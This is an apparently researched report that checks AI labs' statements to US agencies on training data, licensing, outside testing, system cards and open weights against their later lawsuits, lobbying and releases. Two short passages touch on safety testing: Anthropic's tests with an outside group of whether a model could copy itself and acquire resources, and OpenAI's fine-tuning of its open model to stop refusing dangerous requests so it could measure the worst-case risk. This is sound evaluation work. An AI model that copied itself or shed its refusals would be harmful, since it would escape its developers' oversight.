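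These records partly support Meta's filing, which described a real difficulty. The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), confirms that Meta gave up on licensing books because it was harder than expected.

But Meta's example of reviews was poorly suited to books. A published book normally has a named author and a publisher, and Meta had already been negotiating with publishers. Licensing books for training was also possible. Alsup noted in the Anthropic case that another large technology company reached such an agreement with a major publisher in 2024. Meta's statement about reviews was probably true, but it did not describe the owners of the material that authors were suing over. Both of Meta's claims are "partly matched".

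Someone who looked beyond the filing could have learned more. The Copyright Office's notice listed *Kadrey v. Meta* in a footnote. Complete Music Update's *Meta says AI training is fair use in response to author lawsuit* (2023) reported that Meta, in its September 2023 response to that lawsuit, named books among the texts it had used for training. Meta's research paper on its first LLaMA model had already listed Books3 that February, so it was public knowledge that Meta trained on books from at least one pirated collection. The later lawsuit records added the size of the downloads, the failed licensing talks and Zuckerberg's approval.

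Meta had another chance to describe its sources in May 2024, when its staff met Copyright Office officials to discuss the new Llama 3 model. In a four-page letter about the meeting, Meta (2024) described uses of Llama in medicine, farming and education, and reported 1.2 million downloads within a week of release, but did not say where the training data came from. The Office had asked about opt-outs for rights holders, and Meta replied that it supported "solutions that are effective for everyone".

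Unlike Alsup, Judge Vince Chhabria, who ruled for Meta on fair use, treated the downloads as part of the training they were for. The case continues over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file can also send pieces of it to others. The plaintiffs, who are authors, allege that Meta helped other people infringe copyright in this way. Copyhype (2026), a blog critical of Meta, reports that the company considers this distribution fair use too.

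### OpenAI's unexplained book collections

OpenAI's 2024 assurance that it avoided websites known for piracy cannot be tested yet, because no court has published a history of its book collections like the one in Alsup's order. If the assurance describes only OpenAI's web crawler, it would not cover books obtained in other ways, which is the same gap that Anthropic's assurances about crawling left.

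OpenAI's earlier publications left similar gaps, which readers filled with different assumptions. The company had named two of the datasets behind its GPT-3 model "Books1" and "Books2" without explaining where the books came from. In its comment, the advocacy group New Media Rights took them to be books in the public domain, while authors who sued OpenAI in 2023 suspected that Books2 came from pirate libraries.

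### Reading a filing for what it leaves out

In its answer to Question 6, Anthropic changed "AI models" to "Claude", left out the reference to copyright, and did not answer the question about keeping the data. These differences are easy to miss without the agency's wording, so a researcher should save the agency's question with each claim and record which parts the lab answered, changed or skipped.

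A forecaster can also ask which of the lab's categories could include the most controversial source. For Anthropic, that category was public information on the internet, which covers both a government website and seven million pirated books. A category is too broad to be informative if the lab's critics and its lawyers could both accept it as accurate.

Filings by the labs' opponents often suggest which data sources to look for. In its reply comments, the News/Media Alliance asked the Copyright Office to recommend policies against notorious pirate sites. It did not accuse Anthropic of using such sites, but a reader could have seen the request as a reason to check whether the labs' answers ruled them out.

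Specific descriptions of data, like specific plans, are better evidence than vague ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab holds pirated books. If 95% of labs with such books would call their data "publicly available", and so would 90% of labs without them, the phrase raises the estimate only to 51%. If the lab instead denies ever having downloaded from any pirate library, and only 5% of labs with pirated books would deny it, compared with 60% of those without, the estimate falls to about 8%.

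Anthropic's statement in the settlement is specific in this way. It names two datasets and limits the denial to commercially released models, so a reader can see that it covers neither Books3 nor research models. It is also more credible than a voluntary comment, because Anthropic made it to opponents in a contract that needed a judge's approval. A summary can still omit such limits. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a page by one of the authors' law firms, refers only to "commercial models", which could include a model that Anthropic built for sale but never released.

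### Why lawsuits are good evidence but a poor sample

Descriptions of training data are the best-tested type of claim in the filings because a court can force a company to hand over documents it wrote before anyone knew they would matter. Internal messages can also show what individuals knew, which a contract or a finished model rarely does.

The records still have gaps. Anthropic got its spreadsheet back, and a judge let Meta withhold some internal messages about torrenting as confidential legal advice. Lawyers also ask only for what helps their case. The authors who sued wanted to know about books, so their lawsuits produced almost no information about the contractors and users who supplied other data.

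The labs that end up in court are not a random sample either. Bloomberg Law's *Top AI Firms Tell Copyright Office Model Training is Fair Use* (2023) reported that by early November 2023 the Copyright Office had released comments from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Stability AI, Anthropic and Google. Detailed court findings about pirated books exist for only two of these six, Anthropic and Meta. Authors are more likely to sue when they already suspect copying and the company can afford to pay. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* adds that several features of American law strongly affect how people litigate these cases. For example, three authors could start a class action that eventually covered nearly half a million works. A country without class actions would probably produce fewer court records.

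Judging labs by court records can make them look worse than they are. Suppose four of ten labs have hidden a pirated collection behind a vague description, and authors sue three of those four and one of the other six. Court records would then show a hidden collection in 75% of cases, although the true rate is 40%. They can also make labs look better than they are, if the most secretive labs leave so little evidence that nobody sues them. The results for Anthropic and Meta therefore can't be applied to Google or Microsoft as if they were an industry average.

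| Claim | Date of filing | What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's training data includes publicly available internet data (Anthropic) | October 2023 | The phrase could cover pirated books, which Anthropic used to train at least some models | Partly matched |
| Other data comes from third parties, users, contractors and Anthropic itself | October 2023 | The lawsuit was about books | Not testable |
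| Anthropic's crawler follows robots.txt practice and avoids protected pages | October 2023 | The pirate downloads did not involve crawling | Not testable |
| Anthropic conducts legal and ethical diligence on its data | October 2023 | It had legal concerns about pirated books but kept them | Partly matched |
| Anthropic follows best practices in collecting data | October 2023 | It knowingly downloaded over seven million pirated copies | Contradicted |
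| Anthropic filters Claude's outputs | October 2023 | The judge confirmed the filters, and the authors alleged no infringing outputs | Matched |
| Models memorise training data only in limited circumstances (Anthropic) | October 2023 | One exhibit suggests otherwise, but the judge did not decide | Not testable |
| The owners of much online content are impossible to find (Meta) | October 2023 | Plausible for reviews, but Meta had negotiated with book publishers | Partly matched |
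| Meta cannot reasonably license its training content individually | October 2023 | Meta tried with books and gave up, but another company reached a deal | Partly matched |
| OpenAI avoids websites known for piracy | May 2024 | The lawsuits are still pending | Not testable |

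## Did labs that asked for licensing and mandatory testing later support them?

Outsiders learned only through lawsuits what Anthropic and Meta had left out of their descriptions of training data. Requests for regulation are easier to check because they can be compared with the labs' public letters on bills. If the same policy teams write both, the requests and letters should largely agree.

The NTIA's accountability inquiry is a good test of whether labs later supported the rules they had asked for. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all filed comments by the 12 June 2023 deadline, and they disagreed about how much power the government should have over new models.

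### What the four labs asked for

Sam Altman had proposed licensing four weeks earlier, when he told a Senate committee on 16 May that the country needed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Wheeler, 2023). In written testimony collected in *AI labs' statements on governance*, he also said it was vital that developers have their models tested externally before release and publish the results.

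OpenAI was more cautious about outside testing in its filing. It supported licensing for future models, but wrote only that independent assessments "may be increasingly valuable". It listed problems to solve first, such as how to choose the assessors and what to measure a lab against. It also called the scale of computing power it needed "a promising basis" for extra rules on companies like itself. It thought labs could make voluntary commitments before new laws took full effect.

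In its March 2024 report on the inquiry, the NTIA cited OpenAI both as a supporter of licensing and as a commenter who thought voluntary commitments to outside evaluation would be enough. The second citation overstates OpenAI's position, because the company had not offered the commitments as a substitute for law.

Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) made more specific requests. It proposed that developers register large training runs with their own government before starting them. It suggested that "large" could mean at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) for the time being. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the leading model at the time, at about a fifth of that. The register would be confidential and could include the model's size, a safety plan and the procedure for halting the run.

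Anthropic also wanted the law to require companies to have outsiders attack an advanced model to find its weaknesses, known as external red teaming, before releasing it. Developers would have to disclose how they evaluated their models and what they found, though not necessarily to the public. If a model exceeded a risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators.

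These requests came with conditions. Anthropic wrote that good outside red teams should exist before the law required them, because nearly everyone who could do the work was at a private lab. Since November 2022 it had worked with the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test whether its model could copy itself and acquire resources. It found that the auditors still relied heavily on lab staff. It also warned policymakers against "static standards" and preferred rules based on what a model can do, rather than on computing power.

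Microsoft asked for at least as much as OpenAI did. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*, it recommended licences for foundation models and infrastructure providers, and a registry of high-risk systems. Microsoft had described the licence in its May blueprint, *Governing AI*. The NTIA quotes the passage, in which Microsoft envisioned advance notice of large training runs and extensive testing by internal and external experts before release. In July, when several labs made voluntary commitments to the White House, Microsoft (2023) also promised to "support the development of a licensing regime".

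Google disagreed, and in a passage quoted in Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI’s calls for government A.I. czar* (2023), it preferred existing regulators in fields such as health care and finance, advised by a central agency like NIST, to a "Department of AI". Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told the *Washington Post* that he was "not opposed" to a new licensing regulator, which is weaker than support. The Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* notes a weakness in Google's plan, which is that NIST has no authority to enforce rules. But Google did accept that companies using high-risk systems should document them and undergo independent risk assessments, according to Torres's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*.

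Commercial interest alone would not have predicted these differences. Engine, which represents start-ups, told the NTIA that licensing would probably create a "regulatory moat" around established companies. Google was as established as Microsoft and could have expected to benefit too. It may have worried more about its existing products, since it asked that new rules not hinder Search, Gmail or Maps.

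Sorting labs' statements into categories can easily hide differences between their positions. *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, used a nine-hour screening of public statements and counted OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as actual or possible supporters of independent review before training. But its notes show that Google had supported internal reviews and Anthropic had supported registration. Someone who relied on the count would have expected all three to react alike to a bill on outside review.

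### California's SB 1047

Anthropic soon got much of what it wanted on registration. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the government any training run above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's legislature passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, report dangerous incidents and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. They would not have needed a licence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

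OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in a letter to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, summarises this as opposition to requirements such as third-party evaluations and incident reports. In the letter, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued mainly that the federal government should regulate the most capable models and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised any of the bill's provisions. Altman had asked for outside testing but never for state regulation, so the letter is easier to reconcile with his testimony than the summary is.

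Google registered as "oppose unless amended", which fits its filing. Anthropic registered as "support if amended" in July 2024. It wanted legislators to drop a planned state agency and to hold companies responsible mainly for catastrophes they caused, instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand. A year earlier, it had asked for outside testing to be required before release. The two positions are partly consistent, because Anthropic had also warned against fixed standards in its filing and suggested that liability could push labs to evaluate their models properly.

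Legislators made many of the changes. Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. He did not endorse the bill, although it included annual outside audits.

Microsoft at first kept its promise to support licensing. In September 2023 its president testified in favour of a framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included a licensing regime (Smith, 2023). Microsoft also supported a "globally coordinated licensing regime" for the most capable models in a policy paper. But it does not seem to have registered a position of its own on SB 1047, so its view of that bill counts as missing.

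OpenAI and Google asked for different policies in 2023, but both opposed the same bill in 2024. A forecaster who used the filings to predict that the two companies would take different positions would have been less accurate than one who assumed that large companies oppose costly state laws.

### Did OpenAI reverse its position?

Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, accused Altman of calling for regulation and then opposing it. OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterised its position, and pointed to its support for federal legislation.

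OpenAI could reasonably defend its opposition to SB 1047 in 2024 as consistent with its earlier support for licensing. The bill would not have created a licence, and a company can support a single national system while opposing separate systems in each state.

The defence is weaker for other parts of the filing. OpenAI had suggested that developers could be required to assess risks before deployment, and had named computing power as a basis for special rules. SB 1047 combined the two. No publicly known model had reached the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations when OpenAI filed, so the bill covered roughly the generation of models the filing had described. OpenAI therefore can't object that it was writing only about future models.

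A lab's preference for federal rules can be checked against the federal proposals it supports. OpenAI has supported two federal proposals that don't resemble licensing. In 2024 it endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill that would have given the government's AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis for developing voluntary standards and tests. In its March 2025 filing on the AI Action Plan, it proposed a voluntary partnership in which labs that worked with the federal government would gain protection from state laws on frontier models (the most capable ones).

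In May 2025, two years after asking the Senate for AI licensing, Altman came closest to saying whether he still supported it. At a Senate hearing, Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be for America to adopt a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval for AI, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". A licence is a form of prior approval, but Cruz's wording invited that answer, and Altman might still have accepted a lighter licence for a few models.

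The change of president partly explains this, because a lab that asked the Trump administration for a licensing agency in 2025 had little chance of getting one. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 before the 2024 election. New leadership doesn't explain the change either, since Altman was chief executive at both hearings.

OpenAI's support for licensing is therefore judged "contradicted", though not with great confidence. No federal licensing bill came to a vote, so the verdict is based on one answer at a hearing and on the voluntary schemes the company proposed instead of licensing.

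### Preemption and the state laws of 2025

The NTIA had not asked whether federal law should override state AI laws, so the 2023 filings contain little about preemption. In its 2025 comments on the Action Plan, Google asked the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". It also asked that rules on AI applications build on existing regulation, much as it had in 2023.

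A lab can consistently ask for licensing and support preempting state laws, because a national licence would work badly if every state added its own. The two positions conflict if nothing compulsory replaces the state laws. In the spring of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that included no federal standard. Amodei publicly opposed it. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists acting for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon supported it, although a report about lobbyists is weaker evidence than a signed letter. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

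Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much milder than SB 1047. It required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but not to hire outside auditors. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic had asked for mandatory disclosure in its 2023 accountability filing, so this is the clearest case of a specific request in such a filing predicting support for a bill. But Anthropic had a reputation for caution, so many forecasters would have expected it to be the most supportive lab even without the filing.

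Anthropic was also asking for less than before. In July 2025 it had proposed a national transparency law that would require labs to publish their safety plans and summaries of their tests, but not to undergo outside red teaming.

OpenAI's position on SB 53 is harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute records no public stance, while some critics counted the company as an opponent. In a letter to Newsom while the bill was pending, OpenAI warned against a "patchwork of state rules" and proposed that labs could satisfy California by following federal or European commitments. It had asked for something similar in 2023, when it told the NTIA that it strongly supported efforts to "harmonize" expectations for AI. On this point, the company's later lobbying was consistent with its filing.

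Google seems to have left public comment on SB 53 to its trade associations. TechNet, which counts Google as a member, argued that the bill was too broad and could expose trade secrets, but that does not establish Google's own view.

The labs' positions on New York's RAISE Act changed along with the bill. Associations representing Google and Microsoft opposed the version that passed in June 2025, and Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, criticised its fines as a risk to smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. When she signed it in December, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support and asked for a federal law. A forecaster who recorded the labs' positions in June would have missed this later support.

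Political donations show a sharper division. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman donated as an individual, whereas Anthropic donated as a company. It announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. That costs far more than filing a comment, so it is better evidence that Anthropic wants some kind of regulation, though not that it wants any particular measure from its filing.

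Illinois has gone further than California and New York. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a law signed in July 2026 as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit that a lab commissions before then will be better evidence that it wanted one than an audit the law requires.

### Back towards 2023

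In 2026 several labs moved closer to what they or their competitors had requested three years earlier. In June, Google published *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, which suggested a frontier AI regulatory organisation that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. The June date comes from Gondwe (2026), *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*.

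Google's examples of similar bodies include state bar associations and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates stockbrokers. Some of these bodies help decide who may practise a profession, so an AI version could issue something like licences. A reader of Google's 2023 filing would not have expected the company to propose a specialised regulator for frontier models, although Walker's "not opposed" had left the possibility open. Google still did not propose a government department.

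In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, whereas in 2023 Anthropic had wanted only "highly-vetted auditors" to have detailed access to models. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

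A month later, Amodei published a plan much closer to the 2023 filing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. In 2023, Anthropic had asked for outside testing and suggested temporarily placing auditors in companies. Amodei now also wanted the government to have the power to block risky training, which goes well beyond a register of training runs. He announced that Anthropic had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks. The delay has a downside for Anthropic, so it is harder to dismiss as talk than the rest of the plan.

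Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, and *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reported that Altman and Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, had backed him. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", similar to what start-ups had said about licensing in 2023. Altman's support brings him nearer to his earlier position, but he backed a slowdown rather than licensing, and he has not yet faced a bill that would create a licence.

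These changes make a verdict from 2025 look premature. Someone checking at the end of that year whether Anthropic had stood by its request for mandatory outside testing would have found a hesitant letter on SB 1047 and a transparency proposal that didn't include outside testers. They could reasonably have coded the request as "contradicted", but a year later Amodei was asking for outside testing again.

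But almost any lab will return to almost any position if coders wait long enough, so the coding rules set a three-year period for claims without a deadline. For these filings, it ended in June 2026. Altman's support for a slowdown and Amodei's November plan came too late to change the verdicts, but a forecaster should still take them into account. They suggest that a lab may stop asking for a measure while it has no chance of becoming law, and ask again when the politics change.

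### System cards and outside testers

OpenAI also described its own safety practices to the NTIA. It said a key part of its approach was publishing a system card on the risks of "new AI systems that we deploy". By June 2023 it had published two, for GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2.

OpenAI has since published many more system cards, including for DALL-E 3, the reasoning model o1 and GPT-5, but some were late and some models never got one. GPT-4 Turbo, announced in November 2023, had no card of its own. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but didn't publish its card until August. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a card, and a spokesperson told *TechCrunch* that there would not be one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

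The filing makes no exception for lesser models. OpenAI could reply that it had promised cards for systems, not models, since the filing distinguishes between the two. That would be a narrow reading, because outside developers were going to build products on GPT-4.1 and needed to know its risks. The verdict is "partly matched".

Other labs made similar statements. Wei and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all adopted system cards by 2023. Google nevertheless released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing its model card, saying that the release was experimental. Anthropic had made a firmer promise, telling the NTIA that it would publish model cards "as part of all future model releases". It published one with Claude 2 the month after making that promise, and has continued to do so for its main models.

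OpenAI's later conduct has matched its description of its outside testers more closely than its description of system cards. OpenAI told the NTIA that it recruited testers from outside the company and gave them access to systems under development. For GPT-4o, it reported using more than 100 external testers who together spoke 45 languages. It also gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, access to its reasoning model o3 before release.

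The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's new models, compared with months for GPT-4. METR reported that it had received early versions of o3 three weeks before release. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. The claim still counts as "matched" because OpenAI had written that testers would get early access, without specifying how much time they would have.

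When OpenAI filed its comment, it was already publishing system cards and using outside testers, so its descriptions of these practices added little to a forecast that it would continue them. Forecasters would have found it more useful to know which models it would exempt and how quickly it would expect testers to work, but the filing covered neither.

| Claim | Date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
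| Future highly capable models should need a licence (OpenAI) | June 2023 | It proposed voluntary federal schemes, and Altman called prior approval "disastrous" in 2025 | Contradicted; Altman backed a slowdown in September 2026 |
| Governments should harmonise their expectations for AI (OpenAI) | June 2023 | It made the same request to California in 2025 | Matched |
| Developers should register large training runs (Anthropic) | June 2023 | Biden's order required similar reports until 2025, and no later bill isolated the question | Not testable |
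| The law should require outside red teaming before release (Anthropic) | June 2023 | It gave SB 1047 cautious approval, then proposed a transparency law without outside testers | Partly matched; Amodei asked for outside testing again in November 2026 |
| Labs should have to disclose evaluation methods and results (Anthropic) | June 2023 | It endorsed SB 53 | Matched |
| Highly capable models should need a licence (Microsoft) | June and July 2023 | Smith supported a licensing framework that September, but the company did not visibly campaign for one later | Partly matched |
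| Existing regulators should oversee AI, without a "Department of AI" (Google) | June 2023 | It repeated this in 2025, then proposed an industry-funded frontier regulator in 2026 | Partly matched |
| OpenAI publishes system cards for new systems | June 2023 | It published many, but some were late and GPT-4.1 had none | Partly matched |
| OpenAI gives outside testers early access | June 2023 | It continued to do so, reportedly with less time for testing | Matched |
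| Anthropic will publish model cards with all future releases | June 2023 | Its main models have come with cards since Claude 2 | Matched |

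## Did filings on open model weights predict what labs released?

The NTIA's docket on open weights, which closed on 27 March 2024, allows a cleaner comparison between what labs filed and what they did than the accountability docket does. When a lab publishes a model's weights, the release has a date and anyone can download the files. That leaves outsiders less room for dispute than the question of whether a letter on a bill contradicts a request for licensing.

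*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024) deals mainly with general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and could seriously threaten security or public health. After reading 332 comments, the NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks. No federal restriction on publishing weights followed, so the labs' choices reveal more about their own preferences than they would if the labs had been complying with a law.

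A coder first has to decide what counts as open. Meta calls its Llama models open source, although their licence forbids some uses. Microsoft advised the NTIA not to use "open" on its own, because some people use it to mean downloadable weights and others use it to mean the freedom to change and share everything. Here, a model is open if anyone who accepts the licence can download its weights.

### What the labs told the NTIA

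OpenAI (2024) had tried both kinds of release. In 2019 it published GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, and saw no significant misuse. A year later it offered the stronger GPT-3 only through an API, which lets outside developers use a model on the lab's own servers. It told the NTIA that it did this partly to earn money and partly so it could respond to misuse. It had recently worked with Microsoft to stop state-backed hackers from using its models, which would have been impossible if the hackers had been running them on their own machines. It still concluded that open weights and APIs were both "tools for achieving beneficial AI".

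OpenAI also proposed that developers who spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a model should assess whether it could cause a catastrophe before releasing it in any form. Developers of cheaper models would not have to, because the tests could use up much of their budget. OpenAI said that anyone testing an open model should also test what a malicious user could turn it into, for example by training it further. Its rule for itself was not to deploy a system with a "High" risk rating unless safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium".

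Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) was more cautious about the most capable models. Google wanted developers of these models to meet "a very high safety threshold" before publishing weights. It suggested that developers might first have to offer such a model through an API "for an extended period of time without major safety incidents". It also thought that some future models might be dangerous enough to justify a presumption against publishing their weights.

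Meta (2024) made the strongest case for openness. It warned that if the United States restricted open models, other countries would supply them instead. But it also wrote that its strategy was "not absolute" and that it decided case by case whether to release a model. Because training was so expensive, it said, publishing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all". It had already withheld some models, including Audiobox, an audio generator that could have been used to imitate voices. The short summary of Meta's filing in the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* covers only the benefits of openness and Meta's request for common standards, so a forecaster who relied on it would have missed these reservations.

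Microsoft (2024) preferred voluntary frameworks and asked developers to assess risks before any release. It suggested releasing models in phases because nobody can "take back" published weights. But it accepted that a model able to help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons might need a licence, so it had not entirely dropped its 2023 support for licensing.

Stability AI gave the most specific plans. In its *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the company called its next image model, Stable Diffusion 3, "forthcoming" and wrote that it intended to release open versions of its audio models "in due course".

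Anthropic has no known filing in this docket, so its position counts as missing. It did attend a Department of Commerce meeting about open models before the deadline, along with Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, so it may have given its views in person.

### OpenAI's open models of August 2025

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2. Sam Altman had announced in March that an open model was coming. He postponed it twice. The second delay was for more safety tests, and he explained that OpenAI could not pull the weights back once they were out.

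OpenAI tested the larger model much as it had recommended to the NTIA. To imitate a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power, its researchers trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. They then trained it further on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges. The altered models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" in both subjects. In biology, the altered model scored slightly higher than other developers' open models on some tests, but OpenAI judged that it added little to what attackers could already download. OpenAI published the results with the weights.

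By its own cost threshold, OpenAI may not have needed to run these tests. It reported that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million to $6 million at a rental price of two to three dollars an hour. That excludes salaries and earlier experiments, but it is far below the threshold of hundreds of millions. OpenAI thus did more than it had asked of other developers. It may have decided that cost was a poor guide to danger, or that, as a famous company, it would be blamed if something went wrong.

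A reader of the 2024 filing could not have predicted the release itself, because OpenAI had mentioned no plan for one. The immediate pressure seems to have come from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published the weights of R1 in January 2025. R1 rivalled one of OpenAI's best models, and Altman wrote later that month that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI still kept its best models closed. Two days after releasing the open models, it released the more capable GPT-5 only through its own products and API.

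The filing was more useful for predicting how OpenAI would test an open model if it released one. Many developers release open models without publishing the results of trying to make them dangerous, so a forecaster could not have assumed OpenAI would run such tests.

### What happened to the "Medium" rule

The rule about "High" and "Medium" came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks published in December 2023. OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomous operation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It then rated the model again with safeguards in place, and only a model whose second rating was Medium or lower could go on sale.

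OpenAI replaced this framework on 15 April 2025. The new version has only two levels, High and Critical, so there is no longer a Medium level for safeguards to reach. Both levels describe what a model can do before any safeguards. Before deploying a model that reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It said it wanted fewer and clearer thresholds, each tied to a specific duty.

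Three months later, on 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first system that OpenAI treated as High, in this case for biology and chemistry. OpenAI called this a precaution, because it had no firm evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI trained the system to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations and could ban users. It also treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High for biology and chemistry in August, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cybersecurity in February 2026.

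Outsiders cannot establish whether the old rule would have allowed these releases. The safeguards might well have earned ChatGPT agent a Medium rating, but OpenAI no longer gave such ratings. It had publicly replaced the commitment before having to apply it to a High model.

The new rule is harder to check than the old one, though not necessarily weaker, since safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk could be as strict as those that bring it down to Medium. OpenAI used to publish the second rating in its system cards, so readers could see whether a model had passed. Now they have to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, as OpenAI says they are. The new framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, an exception it had not mentioned to the NTIA. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep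 its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

A careful reader of the filing might have expected OpenAI to revise the framework, which was three months old and still labelled a beta version. OpenAI also told the NTIA that it was "constantly iterating on many of the operationalization details". A claim that refers to a company's own policy holds only while that policy is in force, so the coder should save the version in force on the filing date and note when the company replaces it.

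Splitting the claim also helps. OpenAI has deployed its High models with safeguards, as it said it would, so that part is "matched". The part about reaching a Medium rating is "not testable". If a coder recorded only "OpenAI will be careful with dangerous models", the dataset would not show the revision.

For open models, the old rule and the new one have much the same effect. OpenAI had told the NTIA that users can often remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights. An open model therefore has to be safe enough even after someone has tampered with it, and OpenAI tried to show that gpt-oss was.

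### Meta's turn towards closed models

For a year after its filing, Meta acted in line with the case it had made for openness. It published Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, including a 405-billion-parameter version, its largest model at the time. In a letter published with Llama 3.1, Mark Zuckerberg argued that Meta could afford to give its models away because its business did not depend on selling access to them. In April 2025 Meta published two Llama 4 models and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which it then postponed.

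Meta's position changed that summer. It had spent heavily on a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under new leadership. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In April 2026 Meta released the group's first model, Muse Spark, without its weights, and said it hoped to open later versions.

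None of this contradicts the filing, because Meta had reserved the right to keep a model closed for safety or business reasons. The reservation was so broad that nothing Meta did could have contradicted it, so the claim is "not testable". It was also weak evidence of a change in policy, with a likelihood ratio only a little above 1, because a lab that planned to publish everything for the next ten years would probably have added the same sentence on its lawyers' advice.

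Meta's critics gave a clearer warning in a comment quoted by the NTIA. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups wrote that large developers may benefit from openness and "later withdraw commitments" to it once those benefits reach a critical mass. Meta did move in that direction, though not necessarily for that reason. Zuckerberg cited safety, Meta's filing had emphasised cost, and the change of leadership may also have mattered, but outsiders can't tell which reason counted most.

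### Small open models, and two withdrawals

Google's releases have followed the division it described to the NTIA. It sells access to its Gemini models and publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models. The largest Gemma models of 2024 and 2025 had 27 billion parameters, and the largest Gemma 4 model, released in April 2026, had 31 billion. Google has not published the weights of its most capable models, so nobody can test whether it would offer such a model through an API for an extended period before publishing its weights.

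Google became less open in biology, at least for a while. It had told the NTIA that it open-sourced AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, after consulting bioethicists. Six weeks later it announced AlphaFold 3 and let scientists use it only through a website with a daily limit. Many of them protested. In November 2024 Google published the code, but it gave the weights only to academics who applied for them. Google had a commercial reason to keep AlphaFold 3 from competitors, because its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using it to develop drugs.

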